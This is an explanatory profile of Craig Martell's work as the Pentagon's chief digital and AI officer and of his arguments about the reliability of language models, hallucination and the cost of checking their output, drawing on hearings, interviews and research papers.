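# Craig Martell on the reliability of language models and the hype about AGI

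## Martell's career and his plan for AI at the Pentagon

Craig Martell is a computer scientist who served from 2022 to April 2024 as the first Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) of the US Department of Defense. He headed an office also called the CDAO, and its job was to speed up the armed forces' use of data and AI. In June 2025 he became chief technology officer of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin.

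Much of what Martell has said in public concerns generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code. He talks most about large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then write, answer questions and produce code. An LLM sometimes presents a false statement as fact, which people in the field call a hallucination. In an interview for Expert Insights' *What AI Really Is, And Isn't*, Martell said he prefers the word "error" because "hallucination" suggests a thinking being gone wrong.

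Martell's views drew attention because his job was to speed up the military's use of AI, yet he kept telling people to expect less of it. In 2023 he said that generative AI had him "scared to death", and an Associated Press interview in Newsday described his talk at the hacker convention DEF CON that August as a huge hit. The Washington Times (2024) presented his last appearance before Congress as a parting warning against companies that pitch AI as magic, though at the same hearing he called himself "very bullish" on the technology.

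### Career

Martell began in philosophy. He told Expert Insights that AI first interested him as "testable philosophy", a way to test ideas about human behaviour by building artificial systems. He soon concluded that simple statistical patterns solved most of AI's problems, and he still describes the whole field as "statistics at scale". He earned a doctorate in computer and information sciences at the University of Pennsylvania in 2005, taught for about 15 years at the Naval Postgraduate School, and led machine learning at LinkedIn, Dropbox and the ride-hailing company Lyft.

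The Pentagon hired Martell from Lyft in 2022. He left on 15 April 2024, though Radha Plumb, a deputy under secretary of defense, was due to take over from him on 8 April (Edwards, 2024). He then became chief AI officer of Cohesity, a company that backs up and protects other firms' data. Lockheed Martin appointed him vice president and chief technology officer, effective 23 June 2025 (Lockheed Martin, 2025), and he still held that post in January 2026.

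### The office and its hierarchy of needs

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created the CDAO by merging the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the Chief Data Officer and the team behind Advana, the department's analytics platform. Martell's *How Federal Agencies Are Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a statement to a House oversight subcommittee, dates the merger to December 2021. His first *Statement for the Record* (2023) dates it to February 2022, when Hicks gave the new office its mission.

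That mission had five parts. The office was to write strategy and policy, remove institutional obstacles to using data and AI, and build shared infrastructure that the rest of the department could use to develop its own tools. It was also to spread proven tools and provide digital help in a crisis. Offices at this level of the Pentagon mostly set policy for others to carry out. Martell stressed in his *Statement for the Record* (2024), written for his last hearing, that the CDAO also had to "do and deliver".

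Martell said the department wanted "magical AI solutions yesterday". He thought the real obstacle was the data, so he set out an order of priorities that he called the hierarchy of needs. Bloomberg Government traces it to his testimony of 9 March 2023, about eight months before it became official strategy. His own fullest account of it is in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025), the transcript of a hearing held on 22 March 2024.

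Data forms the bottom layer, analytics and metrics the middle, and AI the top. Martell asked whether the department had the right data and whether people could get at it, understand it and build applications on it. For metrics, his office spent much of a year moving people from measuring effort to measuring outcomes. A training programme, for instance, would report what its graduates could now do instead of how many courses it had run. Hicks met senior officials each month with a dashboard of their results in front of her.

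The order follows from his view of AI. A model uses records of the past to predict something about the future, and a prediction is useful only to someone who knows how often such predictions come true. Finding that out requires a measure of success and reliable data about what happened. A unit that buys a model before it has metrics, and good data to compute them, therefore cannot tell whether the model works. Martell told Expert Insights that thousands of vendors would offer to sell the top of the pyramid, but that it was neither the most nor the least important part. He said that the department had to decide for itself what counted as success, and that nobody needed an LLM if a short script solved the problem.

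Martell also had a commercial argument for separating the military's data from the applications that used it. He said vendors tended to collect military data, clean it for one product and lock it inside that product. If a company built a product for the Army and then sold it to the Air Force, it rebuilt the same data and the taxpayer paid again. He compared the data to a word-processing document, which Google, Microsoft or another company can compete to open. Commanders had been asking for a "single pane of glass", one screen with everything on it. He offered them a single plane of data on which any application could run, including one that two people had written in a garage.

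Martell's reasoning about metrics is hard to fault, but his case for putting data first is less general than he made it sound. It fits a model that a unit trains on its own records, such as one that predicts when engines will fail. A commercial LLM arrives already trained, and an office can start drafting letters with it while its own files are still disorganized. Clean data matters again once the model has to answer from those files, but by then people are already using it. Martell admitted that his sequence had a drawback. He said his argument was to "go slower to be more effective later", which nobody fighting a war wants to hear.

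### Central projects and local tools

Martell told the March 2024 hearing that if a central office tried to build all of the department's AI, it would produce a handful of one-off solutions, designed far from the people who had the problem. He therefore planned for the CDAO to take on only a few very large projects that needed its expertise. For everything else, it would supply what he called scaffolding to the "edge", meaning the units closest to the problem.

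The scaffolding consisted of services that a small team could not easily provide for itself. Martell thought that industry should usually build the final model. The first service was data labelling, in which people mark up examples of what a model must learn to detect. The second was converting files such as PDFs and Word documents into structured data, which could otherwise take up all of a unit's time. The third was to be monitoring, which checks whether a model still works as conditions diverge from its training data. Martell said that the department shipped its models and then simply kept believing in them. "I wish we had gotten further on that," he said of monitoring, and he named it as his biggest charge to Plumb.

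The largest central project was Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's effort to let commanders across all the services, and among allies, see and act on the same information. Martell described CJADC2 as a set of habits and the flows of data that support them, and insisted that it was not a product or even a destination. The CDAO built a data integration layer, with a catalogue for finding data, descriptions of what the data meant, and interfaces that let any approved application use it. The layer was meant to replace a routine in which staff passed information between commands by email and PowerPoint, or by turning from one screen to another.

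His office tested the layer about every 90 days in the Global Information Dominance Experiments, using live data and real networks. Software engineers and the owners of the data sat in the room with the military users, and when a user needed something new, the team changed the software within days. At the last experiment of 2023, the department declared a "minimum viable capability", a first version good enough to use. Martell said it stayed in place for commanders afterwards. He also mentioned "some failures" in an experiment with the Indo-Pacific Command but kept the details for the closed session. Palantir and Anduril, two defence technology companies, had done most of the industrial work, and he wanted written requirements within three to six months so that other companies could join.

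Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the subcommittee, pointed out that the Indo-Pacific Command had pieced together its own Joint Fires Network while CJADC2 was still unfinished. Martell replied that much of the data in the network came from his office. The network could be read as a command in the field building what it needed, as Martell wanted, or as a sign that the Pentagon's central effort was late.

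Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether the CDAO should have the power to direct the services. Martell said he was "not a fan" of the idea, because the services knew their own needs and the centre needed authority only over the interface where data passes up and down. He preferred to get data moving first and then settle policy one piece at a time, because nobody could work out in the abstract how the separate laws on military operations and on intelligence should apply to every data flow.

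That restraint had a drawback. Representative Seth Moulton complained that the military was throwing away data from many F-35 missions because it had nowhere to store it, and asked when this would stop. Martell could not say. He later sent a one-sentence written answer deferring to the F-35 programme's chief data officer. The failure was in the bottom layer of Martell's own pyramid, which he was responsible for, and it affected the most expensive weapon the country had bought.

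### The 2023 strategy

In November 2023 the Pentagon released its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), which replaced a 2018 AI strategy and a 2020 data strategy. Martell presented the new strategy to the press (McKay, *U.S. Department of Defense Releases New AI Strategy to Accelerate AI Adoption*, 2023). Washington Technology's *Lockheed hires former Pentagon AI lead as tech chief* (2025) credits him with leading its development and rollout.

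The pyramid is at the centre of the document, with quality data at the base, "insightful analytics and metrics" above it, and "Responsible AI" at the top. Responsible AI means AI that follows the department's ethical principles, and the CDAO also published a voluntary toolkit for checking projects against them. An appendix divides data quality into seven dimensions, including accuracy, completeness and timeliness, with a few test questions for each. One of the accuracy questions is whether the error is tolerable for the intended use.

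The 2023 strategy also includes his division between centre and edge. The 2018 strategy had stressed centralised infrastructure for AI. Hicks said at the launch of the new one that industry had since advanced in decentralised data management and generative AI, and Nextgov's *DOD’s new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption of new technologies* (2023) quoted her on the resulting updates. Under the new strategy, the people who produce data manage it as a product with customers. Units share services where their needs are common but keep their own where their needs are highly specialised. The drafters made an exception for AI development platforms, which they wanted to centralise in part because so few people know how to adapt AI systems safely.

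The strategy is less strict about the order of work than Martell's "go slower". A user who asks for an advanced decision model might first get a plain dashboard and learn from it what to ask for, and its drafters expected data to improve through use. This partly answers the objection that units would wait for years at the bottom of the pyramid. It is stranger, given who led the work, that the strategy left the indicators of success to later guidance, though it gave each part of the department 60 days to name a responsible office.

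### Staff and purchasing

The plan needed people whom the Pentagon struggles to hire. Martell told the Associated Press in 2023 that the department probably did not need data scientists who would stay for 20 or 30 years. He suggested it might instead pay for someone's college in return for three or four years of service, after which the person could take that experience to Silicon Valley. He also considered recruiting at historically Black colleges and universities. A new digital talent management office was to work on such schemes and on a set of new job roles.

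These were still only ideas when Martell described them, and the work he reported in March 2024 was preparatory. His office was tagging staff who already did data and AI work, and had met more than 15,000 students through the department's recruitment programmes. He did not say how many it had hired. Recruitment was still a problem after he moved to Lockheed. In a September 2025 panel discussion, which Schick published as *AI is not Magical Pixie Dust*, he said that a food-delivery app could pay an engineer four times what the defence industry could. He proposed public spending on the scale of the Apollo programme, which had paid for his mother's mathematics degree in exchange for two years' work at a space contractor.

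In 2023 the CDAO opened Tradewinds, an online marketplace where companies submit videos of what they offer and officials can buy from an approved list. By the March 2024 statement, the office had approved 119 of 419 submissions, and 13 had led to awards. At the hearing Martell gave broader totals of 65 contracts with companies new to defence work and 75 with small businesses, many of them concluded in 30 to 60 days.

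By September 2025 Martell put acquisition reform "first and foremost" among the country's needs. He argued that the United States had the technology but lost it in the "valley of death" between a working prototype and a funded programme. Disputes over whether to apply the federal purchasing rules for commercial products or those for negotiated contracts often kept it there. The complaint was old. In 2024 Gallagher had joked that defence secretaries could copy and paste their annual speech about killing the valley of death. On 7 November 2025 Pete Hegseth, by then styled Secretary of War, announced an overhaul of acquisition that made "speed to capability" the guiding principle, according to *War Secretary Announces Strategy Regarding Defense Acquisition Reform* (Lehrer, Sopcisak and colleagues, 2025).

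Martell was now speaking for a company that sells to the government. In the 2024 hearing, Representative Matt Gaetz had used Lockheed as his example of a contractor that might guard its F-35 code and price others out of the data. Martell proposed that the government pay such a firm for access to the data it had worked to prepare, but require it to keep that data open to other builders. He told Moulton later in the hearing that the data itself fundamentally belonged to the government. He joined Lockheed 15 months later. The faster government buying he asked for in 2025 suits contractors well, while his open-data proposal would work against their interests.

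### Criticism of his record

Gallagher opened the March 2024 hearing with a complaint to Martell and the two other witnesses. He said that a year after the last round of testimony, the policies Congress had passed and the department's own directives on AI and software seemed to have made "little progress". Martell agreed that things had to go faster. He said his office had built a "virtuous cycle" in which each useful tool created demand for the next, and that the way to speed up was to keep that cycle going.

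Gallagher then asked by what metrics he would judge his own tenure. "Massive increase in demand for getting it right," Martell replied. He said that a year earlier colleagues had not known what he meant by getting the data right, and now they did. By his own standard this is a weak answer, since demand is not an outcome and he put no number on it. His written statement gave better evidence. By the end of September 2023, 105 of the department's 119 strategic priority metrics drew their current value from data, and Advana had more than 100,000 users. Those figures support the claim of progress on the lower layers of the pyramid. They do not show that any commander made better or faster decisions because of it, which was the purpose of the plan.

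Problems inside the office had become public earlier. DefenseScoop's *CDAO leadership responds to extremely low rating from personnel* (2023) reported the results of a staff survey that scored each category by subtracting the percentage of negative answers from the percentage of positive ones. The CDAO scored –17 on leadership, against a department-wide average of 25, and this was the only negative score in any category across the department. The office was also below average on engagement (27 against 55) and culture (49 against 61), but slightly above average on enablement, at 56. Nearly the entire workforce had responded, and Martell did not blame the results on a small sample.

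He pointed instead to the merger of four organisations, turnover and unfilled posts, and promised supervisor training, regular updates and three internal surveys a year. Gallagher and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, were not satisfied. In a June 2023 letter obtained by DefenseScoop (*Bipartisan lawmakers seek briefing on CDAO’s efforts to address low workforce morale*, 2023), they asked him to explain by the end of the month how he would settle the office's structure and make clear who did what.

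Martell was more candid when Gallagher raised the survey again in March 2024. He said he had turned down many people's requests to do particular things for the sake of economies of scale. He also said he had favoured execution at the expense of communication, "and I own that." The merger explains much of the bad feeling, but it is a weaker explanation for why leadership scored so far below everything else, because that category covered how well information flowed and whether leaders dealt with problems early. Martell expected good news from the next survey, which was due in April, the month he left.

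Martell still supported the Pentagon's adoption of AI in January 2026. At an aerospace conference that month, after new Pentagon memos had called for AI across the whole department, he said that the department "is right in pushing hard for AI", according to Aerospace America. He repeated the hierarchy of needs and told the audience that their AI would not be meaningful without high-quality data. He also said that regulation, which makes government slower than industry to adopt AI, gives government an advantage in validating models.

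## Why he distrusted language models

### "Scared to death"

Martell made his best-known remark about AI on 3 May 2023 at TechNet Cyber, a conference that the military communications association AFCEA held in Baltimore. Asked for his thoughts on generative AI, he replied, "Yeah, I'm scared to death. That's my opinion," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’* (2023). The remark is sometimes placed at DEF CON, which was held three months later.

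He feared that adversaries would use fluent text from language models to deceive Americans. ChatGPT "speaks fluently and authoritatively", he said, so people believe it even when it is wrong, and this made it "a perfect tool for disinformation". He told the audience that if you ask ChatGPT whether you can trust it, its answer is "a very long 'No'". He also feared that his own side would trust the model's wrong answers, because the companies selling it had not built in the right safeguards or given users a way to validate its output.

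The two fears need different remedies. Making models more accurate does not stop a propagandist, who wants false text. To counter propaganda, Martell wanted tools that could detect machine-written content, and he said the United States was "behind in that fight". Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* quotes his appeal to a room full of software vendors: "don't just sell us the generation. Work on detection." Detection does little about the other fear, because an officer who asks ChatGPT a question already knows that a machine wrote the answer and needs to know whether it is true.

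Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who ran the Defense Information Systems Agency, had opened his speech the day before with an AI clone of his voice. When reporters asked him about Martell's remark, he said he was "not scared of generative AI" and called it a challenge the department could meet. His chief technology officer suggested using it for back-office work, drafting contracts and labelling data. Martell objected to using it for labelling. He said that AI labelling tools "just don't work", but that having human experts label the examples did.

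### The DEF CON talk

Martell explained the reasoning behind his second fear in a talk at DEF CON in Las Vegas on 11 August 2023. DEF CON's abstract, *Shall we play a game?*, described how a simulation in 1979 led NORAD, the North American air defence command, to believe that a full-scale Soviet nuclear attack was under way. According to VentureBeat, Martell treated the session like a lecture and kept asking the audience for answers.

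Martell argued roughly that an LLM predicts the next word from the words before it, but people credit it with reasoning because humans evolved to treat anything that speaks fluently as a reasoning being. He said that its makers pursue fluency, which produces hallucinations, and that users have trouble finding these errors because they often ask about subjects they do not know. He concluded that nobody should rely on a model before someone has tested it for the job.

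In his talk, Martell opposed using language models without effective ways to validate their output, and he named coding among the useful applications. The Decoder's headline, *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military*, is broader than what he said.

His account of next-word prediction is accurate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but it does not explain why models make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace hallucination to the statistics of fitting any model to a body of text, and their proof does not depend on predicting one word at a time. They point out that people also speak one word at a time. Whether a system that predicts words can reason is a separate dispute.

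"We as humans, I believe, are duped by fluency," Martell said. His argument needs only the premise that people tend to accept well-written errors, not the evolutionary story behind it. WeLiveSecurity (2023) reported that he had asked ChatGPT who Craig Martell was, and it answered that he was Stephen Baldwin's character in the film *The Usual Suspects*. A quick search would have exposed the mistake, but nothing in the style of the answer would have warned someone who didn't know him. People who are out of their depth often become vague, but Kalai and colleagues note that an LLM that does not know a birthday tends to give an exact date when "sometime in autumn" would be safer.

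Martell also said that people who do not check the output are lazy. This is hard to reconcile with his next point, that checking is often very difficult.

The weakest step in Martell's argument is the claim that the pursuit of fluency causes hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time. They explain hallucinations in two parts, one for each stage of training.

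They show that, in pretraining, producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model that would often fail to tell them apart must therefore also generate falsehoods, at a rate at least roughly twice that of its sorting errors. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, and there are 364 wrong dates for each correct one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contained no errors.

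Later training ought to correct this, but developers judge their models by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses will then outscore one that has the same knowledge but answers "I don't know" when unsure. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Martell was therefore right that language models are trained for something other than truth, but he was wrong to blame their errors on fluency. A model can output "I don't know" in perfect English. Fluency helps explain why people believe the errors, but much less why models make them.

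### The cost of checking

Martell conceded that asking about things you do not know is "one of the real values" of an LLM, but this leaves users to find errors in subjects they don't know. He asked the DEF CON audience to imagine how easily they could pick out the hallucinations in 30 paragraphs of generated text. He called the effort "cognitive load", and it was still his main objection when he testified to the House in March 2024. "If it's a difficult to validate output, then I'm very uncomfortable with it," he said, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024).

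A month before that hearing his office had held a symposium in Washington, where one of the presentations put numbers on the problem. The slides, published with Streilein (2024), in *Maturity Model Opening Remarks*, include a simple model by Blair Johnson of the Georgia Tech Research Institute. A person asks an LLM for an answer, checks it, and asks again until one passes. If each answer passes with probability *p*, the person needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so:

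expected time = (machine time + checking time) / *p*

The LLM saves time only if its acceptance rate is above break-even. The break-even rate is the machine time plus the checking time, divided by the time the task takes by hand. Johnson's table gives these times for three tasks, and the last column below is computed from them.

| Task | By hand | Machine | Checking | Break-even acceptance rate |
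|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Bash script (a short program of system commands) | 5 min | 3 s | 30 s | 11% |
| Summarising ten pages | 45 min | 20 s | 30 min | 67% |
| Extracting entities from a case note | 34 s | 3 s | 34 s | None: the LLM never pays |

A script takes minutes to write and seconds to try out, so the user can throw away eight attempts out of nine and still roughly break even on time. A summary has to be good two times in three, because checking it means reading most of the original text. A faster model would hardly help, because even instant summaries would lower the break-even rate by less than one percentage point. Checking a list of entities takes as long as making one, so even a model that was always right would waste the user's time if the user kept checking it.

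Johnson timed only a few people, all fairly skilled. He expected less skilled people to gain more, because they take much longer to do the task unaided. Martell worried most about these people. Both could be right, since a novice may save more time on each answer and also accept more bad ones. The formula doesn't account for accepted bad answers, because it assumes that the checker catches every error.

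Suppose an LLM writes a sound summary 60% of the time. With a perfect checker, an accepted summary takes about 51 minutes on average, longer than the 45 minutes it takes to write one by hand. A careless checker who misses a quarter of the bad ones will accept 70% of the summaries, and the average falls to about 43 minutes. The LLM now appears to save time, so an office that measured only speed would prefer the careless checker, even though one in seven of the accepted summaries is bad.

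Johnson listed other gaps in his model. People get tired or bored as they retry, and time is not the only cost.

This part of Martell's argument holds up well, and it supports his conclusion even without his theory of fluency. If a model's errors are fairly common, look like its correct answers and take work to find, it is unwise to rely on the model before testing it. This conclusion still allows many uses. In August 2023, in Defense One's *The Pentagon just launched a generative AI task force*, Martell said he was happy to have an LLM write a first draft, because he would edit it and take responsibility for it before sending it to his superiors. For other uses he wanted "acceptability conditions", meaning the measured performance and safeguards a model must have before people may use it for a particular task.

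### Whether hallucination can be removed

In the same interview, Martell guessed that "the more pre-trained data, the more likely that hallucinations." He was wondering whether the Pentagon had enough text of its own to do without a commercial model's training data, and said he did not think scientists knew the answer.

The 2025 result on birthdays suggests that errors about facts that follow no pattern depend on how many of those facts appear only once in the data, rather than on the amount of data. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, and adding text that repeats known facts should reduce errors about them, but adding obscure facts that are each mentioned once could raise the error rate. Martell's guess might therefore come true for some collections of data, but it fails as a general rule.

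He told the House in March 2024 that, according to some research, hallucination "won't ever go away". Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli had argued this two months earlier in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth" function, which assigns the correct output to every input. Learning theory shows that no model can learn every function a computer could calculate, so every model disagrees with some possible ground truth function.

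The theorem is sound, but it does not establish how often a model will be wrong about the questions people actually ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this reply in its title.

An earlier theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has a different limitation. *Innovation* (2026) explains that their framework defines a "fact" as a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai's 2025 paper avoids this problem by dividing possible outputs into valid statements and errors.

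That paper also rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, except in base models, which have only been pretrained. A base model that matches the statistics of its training text will make some errors. But anyone could build a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would be limited, but it would never hallucinate. The practical question is how many questions a model can answer while still declining the ones it would get wrong.

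Kalai and his co-authors would therefore change the scoring of ordinary tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. They warn that giving models a search engine does not fully solve the problem, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

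Models have improved quickly on one test that already penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with difficult factual questions. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, and the maximum is 100. Only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. The real improvement is probably larger, because the new version omits questions that had become too easy.

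The lowest "hallucination rate" on the new version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, not among all its answers. The other failures are partial answers or no answer. A model with a rate of 4% that got 50 of 100 questions right would give two wrong answers.

The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68% of the questions correctly but has an overall score of 46. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, or about two-thirds of those it does not get right. Higher accuracy has therefore not been enough to make models decline questions they cannot answer, though Argon's rate shows that a model can learn to decline them much more often than the systems Martell was criticising.

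### Checking by machine

Even if a model gets much better, someone still has to find its remaining errors. At DEF CON, Martell called for reliable ways to validate output automatically, but he also suggested that one LLM should not validate another and that a human had to be involved. Slides presented at his office's symposium provide some evidence for caution. They describe a test of SelfCheckGPT, which asks a model the same question repeatedly and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of hallucination. One version of its score had almost no relationship to experts' ratings of accuracy, and another had none.

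Mathematics and software can use a stricter checker. Every step in a formal proof follows fixed rules, so a small conventional program can verify it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if an LLM hallucinates while writing such a proof, because the checker rejects the invalid steps and makes the model try again. This is Johnson's retry loop with almost no human checking time and without the risk that a bored human checker misses an error. A low acceptance rate then adds only computing time.

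Later results support Kleppmann's view. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

The method also works on ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs come to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which would take a person almost six years to read at one line per second without stopping. For this kind of work, the effort of checking that Martell described has nearly disappeared.

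Someone still has to decide what to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 test programs built from those libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a simplified model of a computer. They establish that a program will not crash or misuse memory, but not that it does what its users want. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a software verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions.

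A logic bug is a conflict between what a program does and the unwritten rules about what it should do. The program may still run smoothly, so automatic checks miss some of these bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using LLMs to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. In these tests, a language model judges software without a proof to back it up, which is close to the arrangement Martell warned against in his talk.

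Most of the text the Pentagon might want from an LLM has no formal specification. Nobody can write down in logic what makes a ten-page intelligence summary accurate and complete, so a person still has to compare it with the sources. Martell's objection still applies to such text, though better models should make fewer errors.

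## The reliability standard and Task Force Lima

### Acceptability conditions

Martell wanted the Pentagon to set acceptability conditions for each use of a language model, because he did not think it could approve or reject the models in general. The conditions would specify how accurate a model had to be, how often it could hallucinate, and what would catch the remaining errors. A model that passed for one use would have to be tested again for another.

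Martell's own examples from 2023 show how he would have applied the idea. They come from the DEF CON talk, as VentureBeat reported it, and from interviews in Defense One and Newsday.

| Use of a language model | What would catch an error | Martell's view |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of a document | The author edits it and answers for it | Low risk |
| Computer code | Someone compiles it | Low risk |
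| Summarising text for a legal document | A checking procedure, if there is an easy one | Probably acceptable |
| Telling a soldier in the field how to set up equipment | Nothing, until the soldier tries it | Only with "five nines" of accuracy |
| "Anything kinetic", meaning the use of weapons | Nothing he considered good enough | Excluded |

Martell said he was hypothesising about the low-risk uses and not setting official policy, but his reasoning is consistent. An error matters less if it does little harm or if someone is likely to notice it in time. Code may not belong in the low-risk group, because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

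Martell ruled out language models for kinetic uses, but not all AI. The Associated Press asked him whether computer vision could tell friend from foe well enough for drones that fly alongside fighter jets. He called that "an empirical question" and said the military had to decide what precision it would accept, build to that standard and test. He wanted soldiers to have "justified confidence" in a system, which means knowing when it works and when it might not. For instance, he trusted the adaptive cruise control in his own car, but thought the car's lane-keeping was terrible and did not use it.

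The Pentagon could not write such conditions without knowing how the models fail. "I need hackers everywhere to tell us how this stuff breaks," Martell told the DEF CON audience. He said that without this knowledge, the Pentagon could not push companies towards building the right thing. An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss a rare kind of question that a model always gets wrong, and hackers are good at looking for such questions.

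### Five nines

Engineers usually use "five nines" to describe a telephone network or computer system that works 99.999% of the time. Martell applied the figure to correct answers. Under that standard, if soldiers asked a model 100,000 questions a day, it could give one wrong answer a day. A model with 99% accuracy would give 1,000.

To be 95% confident that a model meets the standard, a tester needs about 300,000 independent answers without an error. A model with an error rate of exactly one in 100,000 still has a 5% chance of giving 300,000 answers without a mistake. If one error turns up, the test has to run to about 474,000 answers. An expert who took a minute to check each answer would need 5,000 hours for the shorter test, or about two and a half years of full-time work. The questions would also have to resemble those that soldiers ask, and thousands of rewordings of the same question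 would not count as independent.

For a narrow job, such as setting up one type of radio, it would be cheaper to have experts approve a fixed set of answers and let the software look them up. For a broad job, people may not agree on which answers are correct. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, makes this distinction. An operator can in principle check whether a classifier has correctly identified an enemy vehicle. The same standard is harder to apply to a language model that helps with intelligence analysis or planning, because nobody can count the errors in a campaign plan to five decimal places.

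Martell was still using the figure in September 2025. At the panel discussion that Schick published, he said that start-ups were fast where a 70% or 80% solution was good enough, but that much of defence needed 99.999%. He asked the audience to imagine a mortar whose shells land inside a known oval 99% of the time, so its crew can adjust their aim. He then imagined using a mortar with a 30% chance of hitting somewhere else, between a hospital and a school.

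Martell's mortar example supports a weaker standard than five nines. His good mortar misses its oval one time in 100, and he was comfortable with it because the crew know how it behaves. They need a known error rate that is low enough for their target, which acceptability conditions were meant to provide. That rate is harder to establish for a language model because it changes with the question, whereas test firing shows how widely a mortar scatters.

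The argument also suited his employer, Lockheed Martin, which competes with start-ups and can more easily pay for long testing. But Martell had asked for five nines nearly two years before he joined the company. He also conceded that Lockheed could get better at starting with a 70–80% solution and improving it with the customer.

A more serious objection is that people do not meet the five nines standard either. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, people correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relative position and 71.3% of questions that depended on a distance threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. People also beat all the base models on a simulated version of the test. Still, if an army relies on people who are right 90% of the time, it needs a reason to refuse a model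 that is right 99% of the time.

Martell's best reply is human-machine teaming, in which a trained person corrects the machine's errors and the pair do better than either would alone. This works if the person knows the subject, but it does little for a soldier with unfamiliar equipment, who cannot tell a bad instruction from a good one. Even an expert would have to catch at least 999 of every 1,000 errors to bring a model that is right 99% of the time up to five nines. A better defence of the strict standard in the soldier's case is that the model would replace a printed manual that experts had checked in advance, which is harder to improve on than a colleague's memory.

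### Task Force Lima

Hicks set up Task Force Lima on 10 August 2023, the day before Martell's DEF CON talk. "Lima" is the word for L in the military's spelling alphabet, and the group's first subject was LLMs. Her order, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave it five objectives:

- accelerate promising generative AI projects
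- bring scattered research efforts into one community
- evaluate solutions across areas such as doctrine, training, staffing and policy
- educate people and build a culture of responsible use
- coordinate the department's dealings with other agencies, allies, universities, civil society and industry

None of these required the task force to set an accuracy figure for any use.

Martell's office chaired Task Force Lima, and Navy Captain Xavier Lugo commanded it. Lugo described its work in *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Hicks had given him 18 months so that the group would not study the problem forever. Within 30 days it issued interim guidance with two main rules: existing regulations still applied, and a human was always accountable. Staff who submitted a report could not blame Google or OpenAI for its contents.

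Anyone in the department, from junior enlisted personnel to Strategic Command, could propose a use. The task force was studying more than 160 proposals when Martell spoke to the Associated Press in 2023, and had close to 230 by March 2024. Lugo often mentioned chaplains who wanted help writing sermons, and he thought an open tool was fine for that. For more sensitive work he wanted models that the department could seal inside its own networks, which he compared to a zoo with cages. But people wanted the newest models, which were "in the wild".

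The task force also needed a way to match models to uses. Streilein, the office's chief technology officer, presented the idea of an LLM maturity model at its symposium in February 2024. An assessor would list the capabilities a use required, judge how much the use's success depended on each, and then assess whether a particular LLM was mature enough. The presenters borrowed the six levels of driving automation, which run from a car that does nothing by itself to one that needs no driver. Users would need more confidence in a model the more it did without a person, and much more for firing munitions than for planning.

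This was a sensible way to organise Martell's cases, but the driving levels describe how much a car does by itself, not how well. The maturity model therefore depended on separate measures of performance, and the SelfCheckGPT trial had given little reason to trust automatic ones. The presenters said that other work had found the method promising, but that validating any such score meant comparing it with expert judgement, which takes a lot of time.

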